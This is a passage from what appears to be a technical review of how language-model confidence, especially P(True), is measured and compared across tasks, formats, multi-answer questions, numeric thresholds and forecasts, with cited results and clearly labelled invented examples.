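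*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in larger models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 could supply 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia when the prompt included the original passage up to the missing name or date. They still failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when they answered ordinary questions without thinking first. The standards were uneven, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four. Another comparison in the study avoids this problem. Models found reversed questions, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, harder than direct ones, such as which club Oasis first played at. On multiple-choice versions, the reversed questions were no harder.

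Thinking before answering also recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. Recalling a fact this way is better evidence of knowledge than accepting a supplied answer, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

The gap between a model's judging and its answering is more likely to be a measurement error if it disappears when researchers attribute every candidate answer to the user, use the same instructions for judging and answering, and correct for common answers. A measurement error is also more likely if P(True) rises equally for right answers and for equally plausible wrong ones. If P(True) is still higher for right answers that the model never gives, the model is more likely to know more than it says. Researchers could test this directly by taking questions the model gets wrong and sorting them by whether P(True) is higher for the right answer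 than for the one the model gave. They would then have the model think longer about each question without showing it any candidate answers. If the model knows more than it says, this should correct more of the mistakes in the group where P(True) is higher for the right answer. If the gap is only a measurement error, the two groups should improve about equally.

Even if the knowledge reading is correct, P(True) measures how well the model recognises an answer it is given, not how uncertain it is about the original question. A user deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs that measure, but it can make an open-ended task look easier for the model than it is.

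## Putting different tasks on one true/false scale

Researchers can measure P(True) on almost any task. Comparing scores across tasks, for example to say that a model is less certain about contracts than about chemistry, only works if a P(True) of 0.8 means the same thing on both. Using the same two labels doesn't guarantee this, because the tasks can still differ in where the candidate answers come from, how many of them are right, and the exact question in the prompt.

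### Seven datasets in one format

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) converted seven datasets into a common format for System One models, which are language models that choose from a fixed list of options without writing anything first. Jev, whose probabilities for a statement and its negation nearly added up to one, made this kind of model popular. In the common format, every question comes with a document and a list of options, and the model gives each option a probability.

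| Dataset | Decision | Options | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer about a passage correct? | 2 | 598 |
| HotpotQA | Yes or no, or which of two things | 2 | 598 |
| ConditionalQA | Yes or no, under government guidance | 2 | 445 |
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not significantly change an outcome? | 3 | 527 |
| SciFact | Does an abstract support a claim, contradict it or neither? | 3 | 354 |
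| ContractNLI | Does a contract support a claim, contradict it or not mention it? | 3 | 206 |
| FinQA | Which of four values is right? | 4 | 551 |

The instruction, the layout and the position where the researchers read the probabilities are the same for every task. The number of options varies, so the accuracy expected from guessing ranges from 25% to 50%, and the maximum entropy from 1 to 2 bits. MultiRC is the only task in which the model judges whether a candidate answer is true or false. In one item, five friends each bring a present to Susan's birthday party, and the model judges whether "Five" is the number of presents she received.

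Cheng and colleagues also made true/false versions of 550 of the financial questions. They asked each question three times with the same document, proposing the right value, a wrong value and the letter x as answers. In one example, the three candidates are 57%, 47% and x. They got the wrong values by redoing the calculation with a neighbouring number from the report, such as the same item in a different year.

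They used these questions to test a method for finding the evidence behind a decision, so they don't report whether the probabilities were calibrated. The method's success rate barely depended on the proposed value. A simpler method, which deletes one piece of the document at a time and measures how far the model's probability falls, did much worse when the proposed value was wrong or x.

The design would also suit a study of P(True), since it changes only the candidate and the wrong values are plausible. The x is harder to use as a neutral input for measuring bias, because a model can reasonably reject it for not being a number. Counting it as a false statement would also lower the share of true statements from a half to a third.

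### Function calls

P(True) also works for answers that aren't sentences. A function call is a line of code with which a model operates other software, for example to look up a date or transfer money. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, had eight open models write such calls and then judge them. The AUROCs, averaged over the models, include:

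| Request | P(True) | Sequence probability | Sequence probability, corrected for length | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function available, one call needed | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Several available, one call needed | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| One available, several calls needed | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Several available, several calls needed | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
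| All four kinds mixed | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The last row matters most for comparing tasks, because a mixed AUROC also ranks right answers on one task against wrong answers on another. Ye and colleagues argue that anyone running such a system needs the mixed figure, because setting a different cutoff for each kind of request is rarely practical.

P(True) did no worse on the mixture than on the separate tasks, although it ranked calls less well than sequence probability throughout. The length-corrected probability scored lower on the mixture than on any separate task, which suggests that its values mean different things for different kinds of request. The differences are small, though, and for a single model the standard error of P(True)'s AUROC is three points on the mixture and five to eight on the separate tasks.

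The last column shows why mixed AUROCs can mislead. The number of tokens in a call is a poor predictor of whether the call is right, but it predicts better on the mixture than on any separate task, probably because requests that need several calls are both longer and harder. A score can therefore have a higher AUROC on a mixture just because it reflects which task a question came from.

Ye and colleagues also added requests that the available function couldn't satisfy. They kept only those where the model made a call anyway, so every added call was wrong. This added 37 to 215 wrong calls, depending on the model, so the base rate changed by a different amount for each model.

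On the mixture of answerable requests, P(True) was mostly lower than the share of calls that were right. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports nearly the opposite on scientific questions, where many models gave almost every answer a P(True) close to 1, with no meaningful relation to whether it was right. A table of these scores by subject would make such a model look equally certain about every subject.

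### Audio questions

*Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) used one true/false prompt for three audio models on six benchmarks. The prompt contains the question, a proposed answer, and instructions to judge whether the answer is true or false based on the audio, without relying on common sense or outside knowledge. The score therefore differs slightly from an ordinary P(True). For example, if a recording contains only static and a model correctly answers that a piano has 88 keys, it should judge its answer false.

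These are the accuracies and P(True) AUROCs on three of the benchmarks:

| Model | General audio (MMAU) | Unanswerable questions (AQUA-Bench) | Sounds that may be absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 71%, 0.82 | 68%, 0.79 | 89%, 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 73%, 0.78 | 76%, 0.52 | 89%, 0.55 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 74%, 0.72 | 18%, 0.89 | 80%, 0.44 |

With the same prompt, the same model's P(True) can be excellent on one benchmark and worse than guessing on another. The base rate of correct answers also varies, because each model judges its own answers. Audio Flamingo 3 got 80% of the candidates right on the last benchmark but only 18% on AQUA-Bench. If a P(True) of 0.70 were calibrated on the last benchmark, correcting for the base rate would lower it to 0.11 on AQUA-Bench. That figure only illustrates how large the effect can be, since the AUROCs of 0.44 and 0.89 show that the model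 doesn't score answers the same way on both benchmarks.

The 18% may come from the format of the original test. AQUA-Bench always puts the option of declining to answer last. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* moved the right answer through every position and found that Audio Flamingo 3 chose it only 20% of the time when it was fifth, compared with 55% in other positions. The true/false prompt doesn't show the options, but their order still affected how many of the candidates were true.

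The two audio studies get very different results from similar prompts. For Qwen2.5-Omni 7B on MMAU, Kuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.82, while the other study reports 0.59 for a prompt that also asks whether the audio supports the answer. This gap of 0.23 is almost twice the largest gap between benchmarks in Kuan and colleagues' results for this model. Kuan and colleagues rescale the probabilities of "true" and "false" to add up to one, whereas the other paper's formula uses only the probability of the affirmative answer. The prompts and option orders also differ, and neither study tests which difference matters.

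The second study also used its prompt on the same benchmarks with and without answer options, which tests whether a true/false judgement carries over between formats. Averaged over four models, the results were:

| Benchmark | Accuracy with options | Accuracy without | AUROC with options | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 69.6% | 29.3% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| MMSU | 57.1% | 29.5% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
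| MMAR | 53.9% | 28.2% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| AQUA-Bench | 49.9% | 59.4% | 0.65 | 0.50 |

On the first three, removing the options lowered accuracy by 26 to 40 points but hardly changed the AUROC. This isn't good evidence for a shared scale, because the scores were close to guessing in both formats. The averages for AQUA-Bench combine very different results from the four models, which ranged from 0.27 to 0.91 with options.

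### Keeping the original formats

Some researchers leave the questions in their original form instead of converting them to true/false statements. This avoids conversion errors and measures uncertainty about the question the model actually answered, but each question format then needs its own uncertainty measures.

Moore and colleagues used four families of uncertainty measures on 30 models. One was for multiple choice, and the other three were for free answers, covering the whole answer, the part before the closing brace, and the first token alone. On the multiple-choice version of their general-knowledge questions, every model had at least one measure with a calibration error of about 0.1 or less. Some measures were also well calibrated on free answers, especially the average entropy over the most likely tokens at each step.

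Training models to follow instructions made many of the multiple-choice measures worse but improved some of the free-answer ones. This could be a real difference between choosing an answer and writing one, or it could come from the change of measure. The comparison with people has the same problem. Model uncertainty tracked human uncertainty on the multiple-choice questions but hardly at all on free answers. For multiple choice, human uncertainty could be measured by how widely people's choices were spread, but for free answers only response times were available. Even on the multiple-choice questions, models matched response times less consistently than they matched the spread of choices, so the human measure probably explains part of the difference.

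*CritiCal* (2025) separates uncertainty about a question as a whole from confidence in one particular answer. Uncertainty was better calibrated on open-ended questions and confidence on multiple-choice ones, so the choice of measure can change the conclusion about which format a model handles better.

*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures confidence with option probabilities for multiple-choice questions, but with P(True) and sequence probability for open-ended ones. This is a reasonable way to check whether an effect appears in both formats, but the confidence levels can't be compared between them, because the top probability among four options is never below 0.25 and P(True) can be close to zero.

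### Dividing by the maximum, or correcting for chance

Normalised entropy divides the entropy over K options by its maximum:

$$\bar{H} = \frac{H}{\log_2 K}$$

The result runs from 0 to 1 for any number of options. *Reinforcement Inference* describes a system that asks a question again when the entropy exceeds a cutoff, and uses this formula to convert the cutoff for ten options into one for four. The ten-option cutoff is 0.8 nats (units based on natural logarithms), about 35% of the maximum, so the four-option cutoff should be 0.35 × ln 4, or about 0.48 nats. The paper gives 0.78, apparently an arithmetic error. That cutoff would be 56% of the maximum, so the system would ask again less often.

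Even without such slips, equal normalised entropies don't mean equal chances of being right. If the top answer has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, the normalised entropy is 0.47 with two options, 0.31 with four and 0.24 with ten. Raw entropy instead rises with the number of options in this case.

Some researchers instead divide the entropy by the logarithm of the model's whole vocabulary size, as Moore and colleagues do for one of their measures. This also works for free answers, one token at a time, but the score again depends on the number of options. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an even split between two labels gives 0.06, while one between ten labels gives 0.20.

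Accuracy has a similar problem, since guessing gets 25% with four options and 50% with two. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random from N options. Its accuracy A is then k + (1 − k)/N, and solving for k gives the usual correction:

$$k = \frac{A - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, applied the correction for lucky guesses to a test in which a model has to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error. They kept the same 30 faulty sentences and changed only the number of correct sentences around them. Going from four options to 100 lowered the corrected score of Gemini 3 Pro from 98% to 86% and that of EXAONE 4.0 from 75% to 13%. Even after the correction, the larger test is harder because the model has more correct sentences to mistake for the faulty one.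 With 100 options drawn only from the easier sentences, EXAONE 4.0 scored 71%.

For true/false statements, N is 2, so an accuracy of 85% becomes a corrected score of 70%. This correction is only fair if half the statements are true. If 80% are true, a model that always answers True gets a corrected score of 60%, even though its answers don't depend on the statements. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem.

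The Brier score needs a baseline as well. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives the expected score for guessing among four options with a confidence of 25%, which is 0.1875. For true/false statements with a P(True) of 0.5, it is 0.25. A Brier score of 0.20 is therefore worse than guessing on the first test and better on the second. More generally, always answering with the base rate b gives a Brier score of b(1 − b), so tests with different base rates are easier to compare with

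$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{b(1-b)}$$

This is 0 for a model that only knows the base rate and 1 for a perfect one.

### Confidence in the answer or in the favoured side

P(True) is a model's confidence that a statement is true. If P(True) is 0.1, the model's verdict is False, and its confidence in that verdict is 0.9. Confidence in the verdict is the larger of P(True) and 1 − P(True), so it ranges from 0.5 to 1, while P(True) ranges from 0 to 1.

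Each has its own measure of success. For P(True), we count how many statements are true, and for the favoured side, we count how many verdicts are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) goes wrong when a researcher combines one with the other. Take 100 statements from a perfectly calibrated model:

| P(True) | Statements | True | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
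| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Comparing P(True) with the share of true statements gives an ECE of zero. Comparing the probability of the favoured side, which is 0.9 throughout, with the share of correct verdicts also gives zero. But if we compare P(True) with the share of correct verdicts, the second row has a confidence of 0.1 and an accuracy of 90%. The gap is 0.8 for half the statements, so the ECE is 0.4.

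The mistake is harder to see when two tasks with different kinds of confidence share the same bins, because overconfidence on one can cancel out underconfidence on the other.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of confidence, which eleven models stated as numbers. On true/false trivia, the score is the model's confidence in the side it favoured. On HaluEval, a set of right and deliberately wrong answers, it is the model's confidence that the answer it was given is right. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy in both cases, but on HaluEval "accuracy" is the share of supplied answers that were right, which was 52% for every model.

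A model that gives every right answer a 0.6 probability of being true and every wrong one 0.4 would have an average confidence of about 50% on HaluEval, so it would look almost perfectly calibrated by this measure. If it were scored on its confidence in whichever label it favours, it would be severely underconfident, with 60% confidence and 100% accuracy. High overconfidence on HaluEval therefore means that a model accepts too many statements as true, and it can't be ranked against the figure for trivia. P(True) is the better choice for comparing true/false tasks, because scoring the favoured label hides a bias towards "true" or "false".

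### A worked comparison with invented numbers

This example uses two tests with 100 questions each. The geography test gives four options per question, such as Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth for the capital of Australia. The literature test takes free-form answers to questions such as who wrote *Middlemarch*. All the numbers below are invented.

We use the proposed-answer format for both tests. For geography, we have the model judge all four options, which gives 100 true and 300 false items. For literature, we use the reference answer, George Eliot, and one wrong answer, such as Jane Austen, which gives 100 of each. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model only ever gives a P(True) of 0.8 or 0.1:

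| Items | Number | P(True) of 0.8 | P(True) of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, true | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Geography, false | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Literature, true | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Literature, false | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The model rejects 90% of the false items on both tests, but it recognises more of the right answers in literature, so its results should be better there.

We then make the base rates equal by keeping just one wrong option, chosen at random, for each geography question. We assume that the model still accepts 10% of them. The scores before and after are:

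| Measure | Geography, 25% true | Literature, 50% true | Geography, 50% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average binary entropy | 0.53 bits | 0.58 bits | 0.57 bits |
| Accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| ECE | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Skill | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

When the base rates differ, the model is equally accurate on both tests, but it seems more certain and better calibrated in geography and has a slightly better Brier score there. When the base rates are equal, it does better in literature on accuracy, ECE and the Brier score, and the difference in entropy almost vanishes. The same model's results change because the first version of the geography test had more false items, which it handles better than true ones.

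Literature scores better in both comparisons on AUROC and skill, which account for the base rate. We can compare the tests on the other four measures only when both have the same base rate.

### Telling a shared scale from equal difficulty

The model does worse in geography even when the base rates are equal. Two tasks can share a scale even if one is harder, just as one thermometer can correctly measure two rooms at different temperatures.

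We can check the scale by comparing items with the same score. Before we equalised the base rates, 70% of the geography items with a P(True) of 0.8 were true, compared with 89% in literature, so the same score meant different things. Afterwards, the figures were 88% and 89%. For items at 0.1, 25% and 18% were true, a difference that could easily be chance with fewer than 125 items in each group. The two tests are now on roughly the same scale, and the remaining gap in AUROC suggests that geography is harder for this model. The wrong answers don't explain the gap, because the model rejects them equally often on both tests.

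Even when questions share a format, differences in difficulty can distort the scale. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to measure this. Given a person's sex and current age, a model guesses their age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability, so the researchers know how hard each question is without relying on any model's confidence. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. For guesses within 20 years, average confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. The models were therefore overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one.

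If items with the same P(True) are true at different rates on two tasks, the cause could be the conversion to true/false statements or a difference in difficulty. To find out which, a researcher can compare questions of similar difficulty from the two tasks. Difficulty has to be measured independently of P(True), for example by how often the model answers the original question correctly without seeing any options. If the mismatch disappears, difficulty probably caused it; otherwise, the prompt, the candidate answers or the labels are more likely causes.

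### What to report alongside the scores

Other researchers can only make these checks if a paper gives enough detail:

- **Source of the candidates.** Did they come from the reference answers, the test's own wrong options, another model or the model being tested? If someone wrote the wrong answers for the test, the paper should include the instructions.
- **Base rate.** The paper should give it for each task, not just for the whole collection, and for each model if the models judge their own answers.
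- **Prompt.** The full text matters, including whether the answer appears as the model's own and whether the question is about truth or about support from a document or recording.
- **Tokens counted.** A reader needs the list of forms that count as True and False, whether the probabilities were rescaled, and how much probability went to other tokens.
- **Bias correction.** If there was one, the paper should give the formula and the data used to fit it. If there was none, it should say so.

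Studies should also report how they handle unusable replies. *ConfidenceBench* keeps refusals and scores them as random guesses with 25% confidence, because dropping them would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better. Michael and colleagues dropped unusable replies and then kept only the questions that every model had answered, which cut their logical reasoning test from 230 questions to 86.

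## Questions with several right answers, degrees of precision or unknown outcomes

Most tests so far use questions with one right answer that somebody already knows, but many real questions are different. Someone who asks for a headache drug would accept several answers, "England" and "Yorkshire" can both be true of the same birthplace, and nobody yet knows who will win the next election. True/false statements suit some of these questions well but hide important differences between others.

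### Several right answers

Suppose a model that can reliably recognize small primes is asked to name a prime number below 10, and it answers 2, 3, 5 and 7 a quarter of the time each. Its top-answer probability is 0.25 and its entropy is 2 bits, the same as if it were guessing at random on a four-option test. But if we ask whether each of these numbers is a prime below 10, P(True) should be close to 1 for all four.

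The four judgements add up to about 4, which is correct here because more than one answer can be right. It would be an error under the earlier entropy derivation, which assumed a single right answer. If P(True) is calibrated and the list of candidates is complete, the total equals the number of right answers on average. Rescaling the judgements to add up to one would return each one to about 0.25 and undo the benefit of converting the question.

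Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built a benchmark called MACE to study this. It has 12,000 questions about awards, political offices, regions, numbers, rivers and languages, each with one, two, four or six right answers. The wording hardly changes with the number of answers. For example, a question may ask for one person who won a certain award between two years, and widening the range of years lets in more winners. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

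| | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Sequence probability, corrected for length | 77.6% | 76.4% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 75.4% |

When a question has more right answers, the model is right more often, but every measure of its confidence falls, agreement most of all. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model is asked 20 times to name a headache drug and answers ibuprofen 12 times and acetaminophen 6 times. Both are right, so the model is right 90% of the time, but agreement gives acetaminophen a confidence of only 0.3 (6 of 20). Sequence probability falls for a similar reason. Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, so a model that has learned this must split its probability between "Martin"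 and "Frederick" at the first word.

P(True) is steadier because the model doesn't have to choose between right answers when it judges one of them. But accuracy rose by 14 points, and a calibrated P(True) would have risen as much. It fell by 4 points and was too high throughout. The direction of the change also varied by model, with P(True) rising from 69.5% to 78.5% for Qwen2.5 32B and falling from 53.1% to 45.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

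Wang and colleagues also mixed questions with different numbers of right answers, as a real user would. Each cell below gives the AUROC on questions with one right answer, then on the full mixture:

| Model | P(True) | Agreement | Summed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.759, 0.685 | 0.815, 0.770 | 0.816, 0.778 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.729, 0.667 | 0.802, 0.753 | 0.805, 0.767 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.762, 0.710 | 0.784, 0.753 | 0.802, 0.771 |
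| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.782, 0.751 | 0.786, 0.752 | 0.826, 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.790, 0.770 | 0.753, 0.713 | 0.791, 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.813, 0.763 | 0.782, 0.758 | 0.820, 0.784 |

They describe methods that ask the model a second question as more stable. One such method, P(True), had a more stable average level, but its AUROC fell more than agreement's did for four of the six models. On the mixture, P(True) was the best of the three measures only for Qwen2.5 32B.

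### Adding up the answers

The last column of the table is their remedy. They sample 20 answers and add up the sequence probabilities:

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{i=1}^{20} p(s_i)$$

The original version first groups answers by meaning and drops unlikely groups, but summing without these steps works about as well. The idea is that a model's confidence should include every answer it rates as good, not only the one it rates highest.

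The sum doesn't quite do this, because it counts an answer each time it appears. A model that gives one answer with a probability of 1 scores 20. The model that splits its probability evenly between four primes scores 20 × 0.25, or 5, so it still looks only a quarter as confident. Counting each distinct answer once would give both models a score of 1, but a model that split its probability between four wrong answers would also score 1. Wang and colleagues ran into an extreme form of this problem. When they rescaled the groups to add up to one before summing all of them, every question got the same score and AUROC was exactly 0.5.

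This may explain why the gain over agreement is only about one to three points on the mixture. The sum scores the question as a whole, so someone who wants to know whether ibuprofen is a good answer still needs something like P(True).

### When the true answer is a distribution

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard that a model should give each right answer in the correct proportion. They estimated these proportions by counting how often each answer appears together with the question's key words in English Wikipedia. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, so the target proportions are 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna.

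Call the target p* and the model's distribution p. They split the total uncertainty, the cross-entropy between the two, into two parts:

$$-\sum_i p^*_i \log_2 p_i = \underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \log_2 p^*_i}_{\text{spread of the right answers}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p^*_i \log_2 \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}}_{\text{the model's error}}$$

More training can reduce the second part but not the first. A good uncertainty measure should therefore be high when the second part is high. Here are two invented models:

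| Model | Elsa | Anna | Entropy of its answers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.91 bits | 0 bits |
| B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 1.29 bits |

Entropy ranks the models in the wrong order, because model A looks much less certain but matches the target exactly. This is less of a risk when there is only one right answer. The error is then −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer, and high entropy means that no answer, including the right one, has a high probability.

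When a question can have several right answers, the model's answer probabilities alone cannot determine its error. Any given distribution over K answers could match the target exactly, so that the error is zero. But the only right answer could also be the one with the lowest probability. That probability is at most 1/K, so the error would be at least log₂ K. Any score computed from the distribution would be the same in both cases.

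The experiments support this. Tomov and colleagues measured how often the uncertainty score was higher for whichever of two questions had the larger error, where 0.5 is chance. For Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy reached 0.91 on ordinary trivia but only 0.55 and 0.66 on two sets of questions with several answers. On the first of those sets, all results across six models and seven measures were between 0.49 and 0.65.

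These results depend on the strict standard. Under it, Model B has a large error because it almost always answers "Elsa" and rarely "Anna", though it is never wrong and most users wouldn't mind. On MACE, where an answer only has to be right, semantic entropy still had an AUROC of 0.725 for Llama 3.1 70B on the full mixture. So measures that fall to near chance when the standard is matching a distribution can still be fairly good at catching wrong answers.

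The main experiments didn't include P(True). The proof doesn't rule it out either, because a model's judgement of an answer is information that can't be computed from its answer probabilities. But P(True) should be close to 1 for both Elsa and Anna, so it wouldn't reveal the two-to-one split.

### Missing knowledge, many answers and ambiguous wording

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates three reasons for uncertainty. Its dataset has 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one that nobody can answer without more information. For example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers, while nobody can answer "When was that building constructed?" without knowing which building it refers to. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and people checked and corrected them.

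The study compares 16 uncertainty measures on five models. P(True) isn't one of them, but a close relative is. The model sees the question and its own answer, then states the probability that the answer is right. The AUROCs for this measure were:

| Model | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.691 | 0.607 | 0.651 |
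| Gemma 3 12B | 0.723 | 0.676 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.793 | 0.701 | 0.773 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.819 | 0.519 | 0.740 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.921 | 0.625 | 0.662 |

The other measures mostly got worse too. Questions with several right answers made models look too uncertain about correct answers, while ambiguous questions made them look too certain because they picked one interpretation and answered confidently. Three of the five models never asked what the question meant, and the other two did so at most 3.5% of the time. The study counts any answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, even one that fits a reasonable interpretation.

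The large drops in the middle column are surprising, since acetaminophen shouldn't be harder to judge just because ibuprofen is also a right answer. Faulty labels may be part of the reason. The two strongest models were slightly less accurate when there were several right answers, while the three smaller ones were more accurate. Perhaps the strong models sometimes gave valid answers missing from the reference lists, in which case the study would mark a confident, correct answer as wrong. GPT-4.1 made only 44 recorded mistakes on these questions, so a few such cases could lower its AUROC considerably. Wang and colleagues warn about incomplete lists in older datasets and had experts check their own lists.

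A single P(True) can't tell these three situations apart. Take a film that was shot in 2000 and released in 2001, and the statement "The film was made in 2001." A score of 0.5 could mean that the model doesn't know the dates, or that it knows both dates but not which one "made" refers to. A score of 0.95 doesn't show whether 2001 is the only right answer. More statements can help:

| Situation | Original candidate | Another candidate | Original candidate, with the meaning spelled out |
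|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | About 0.5 | May also be about 0.5 | Still about 0.5 |
| Several right answers | Near 1 | Also near 1 if right | Still near 1 |
| Ambiguous wording | About 0.5 | May also be about 0.5 | Moves towards 0 or 1 |

Scoring a second candidate answer shows that a question has several right answers, but not whether the model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because the question is ambiguous. To tell these apart, the researcher has to replace the ambiguous "made" with "released" or "filmed". This only works if the researcher notices the ambiguity, which the model's score may not reveal. If the model assumes that "made" means "released", P(True) will be close to 1 even before the word is replaced.

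### How precise the statement is

The actress Judi Dench was born in York, which is in Yorkshire, which is in England. A consistent model can't be more confident in York than in Yorkshire, or in Yorkshire than in England. Suppose its scores are:

| Statement | P(True) | Binary entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Judi Dench was born in York | 0.60 | 0.97 bits |
| Judi Dench was born in Yorkshire | 0.80 | 0.72 bits |
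| Judi Dench was born in England | 0.97 | 0.19 bits |

The model's knowledge of her birthplace is the same in every row. If one dataset records birthplaces as countries and another records them as towns, the model will look more certain on the first even if it knows just as much about the people in the second. York and Yorkshire can both be correct answers, so rescaling their scores to add up to one would be a mistake.

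The two true/false formats can also give different results when an answer is imprecise. One trivia question asks where in England Judi Dench was born. The verification statement "Judi Dench was born in England" is true, but in the proposed-answer format "England" is a poor answer because the question already contains it. Researchers who use verification statements should therefore check that each candidate answer is as precise as the question requires.

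Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make answers more reliable by making them less precise. They sample 100 answers from Llama 3 8B and group them by meaning. Starting with the most common answer, they add similar ones to form larger and larger sets, and GPT-4o writes a vaguer claim to cover each set. For the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, the claims go from Kiev to "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and then to anywhere in Ukraine. They use questions with known answers to work out how large the sets must be to reach a chosen accuracy.

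Accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, both on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and on Natural Questions. But some claims lost nearly all their content. A model trained on this data rewrote a date of birth first as just the year, and then as "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is likely to be true but almost useless. A high P(True) can likewise reflect either extensive knowledge in the model or a statement with very little content.

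### Recovering a distribution over numbers

Precision matters even more for numbers. A model may know roughly how long the River Thames is and still give a low P(True) to "The Thames is 346 km long". We can learn more from a series of statements that the river is longer than 200 km, longer than 300 km, and so on. For any number X and two thresholds a and b, with a below b,

$$P(a < X \le b) = P(X > a) - P(X > b)$$

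Suppose the model gives a P(True) of 0.95 to "longer than 200 km", 0.80 to 300 km, 0.30 to 400 km and 0.10 to 500 km. Subtracting neighbouring scores gives the whole distribution:

| Length | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 km | 1 − 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 200 to 300 km | 0.95 − 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 300 to 400 km | 0.80 − 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 400 to 500 km | 0.30 − 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Over 500 km | 0.10 | 0.10 |

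If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the median is 360 km, where the score would cross 0.5. Closer thresholds show the distribution in more detail, and when the answer is a whole number, such as a count of countries, thresholds spaced one apart recover the exact distribution.

The scores should not rise as the threshold rises. If the model gave 0.35 to "longer than 500 km" but 0.30 to "longer than 400 km", a length between 400 and 500 km would have a probability of −0.05. This could easily happen, since models often give inconsistent scores to related events in separate prompts. Replacing both scores with their average, 0.325, removes the inconsistency.

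Answer bias is harder to notice because the scores can still fall in the right order. A model biased towards answering True will accept too many "longer than" statements, which makes the estimated lengths too high, or too many "shorter than" statements, which makes them too low. Using both kinds of statement reduces the bias, as it does for any statement and its negation.

Threshold statements have reliable labels because one known length determines them all. But the choice of thresholds affects the results, much as the choice of wrong answers does. Adding "longer than 1 km" would lower the average Brier score without showing that the model knows anything useful. The total Brier score over evenly spaced thresholds is less affected because an easy statement adds almost nothing to it. Entropy also depends on the thresholds: it is 1.92 bits for the five ranges above and would be one bit higher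 if we split each range into two equally likely halves. Comparing uncertainty about rivers with uncertainty about dates therefore requires comparably fine ranges. For lengths, the width of each range could be a percentage of the true value.

### Forecasts

When a model judges a forecast, nobody knows the correct label yet. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, mostly use yes/no questions, which are easy to score once the outcome is known. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, argue that such questions are poor training material because a model has about a 50% chance of being right even if its reasoning is wrong, so training often rewards bad reasoning.

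They instead generated open-ended questions from news articles, trained on about 52,000 of them about events up to April 2025, and tested on later events. One question generated by the same method asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This score equals the answer's accuracy (1 or 0) minus its Brier score, so the model does best by finding a likely answer and giving its actual confidence.

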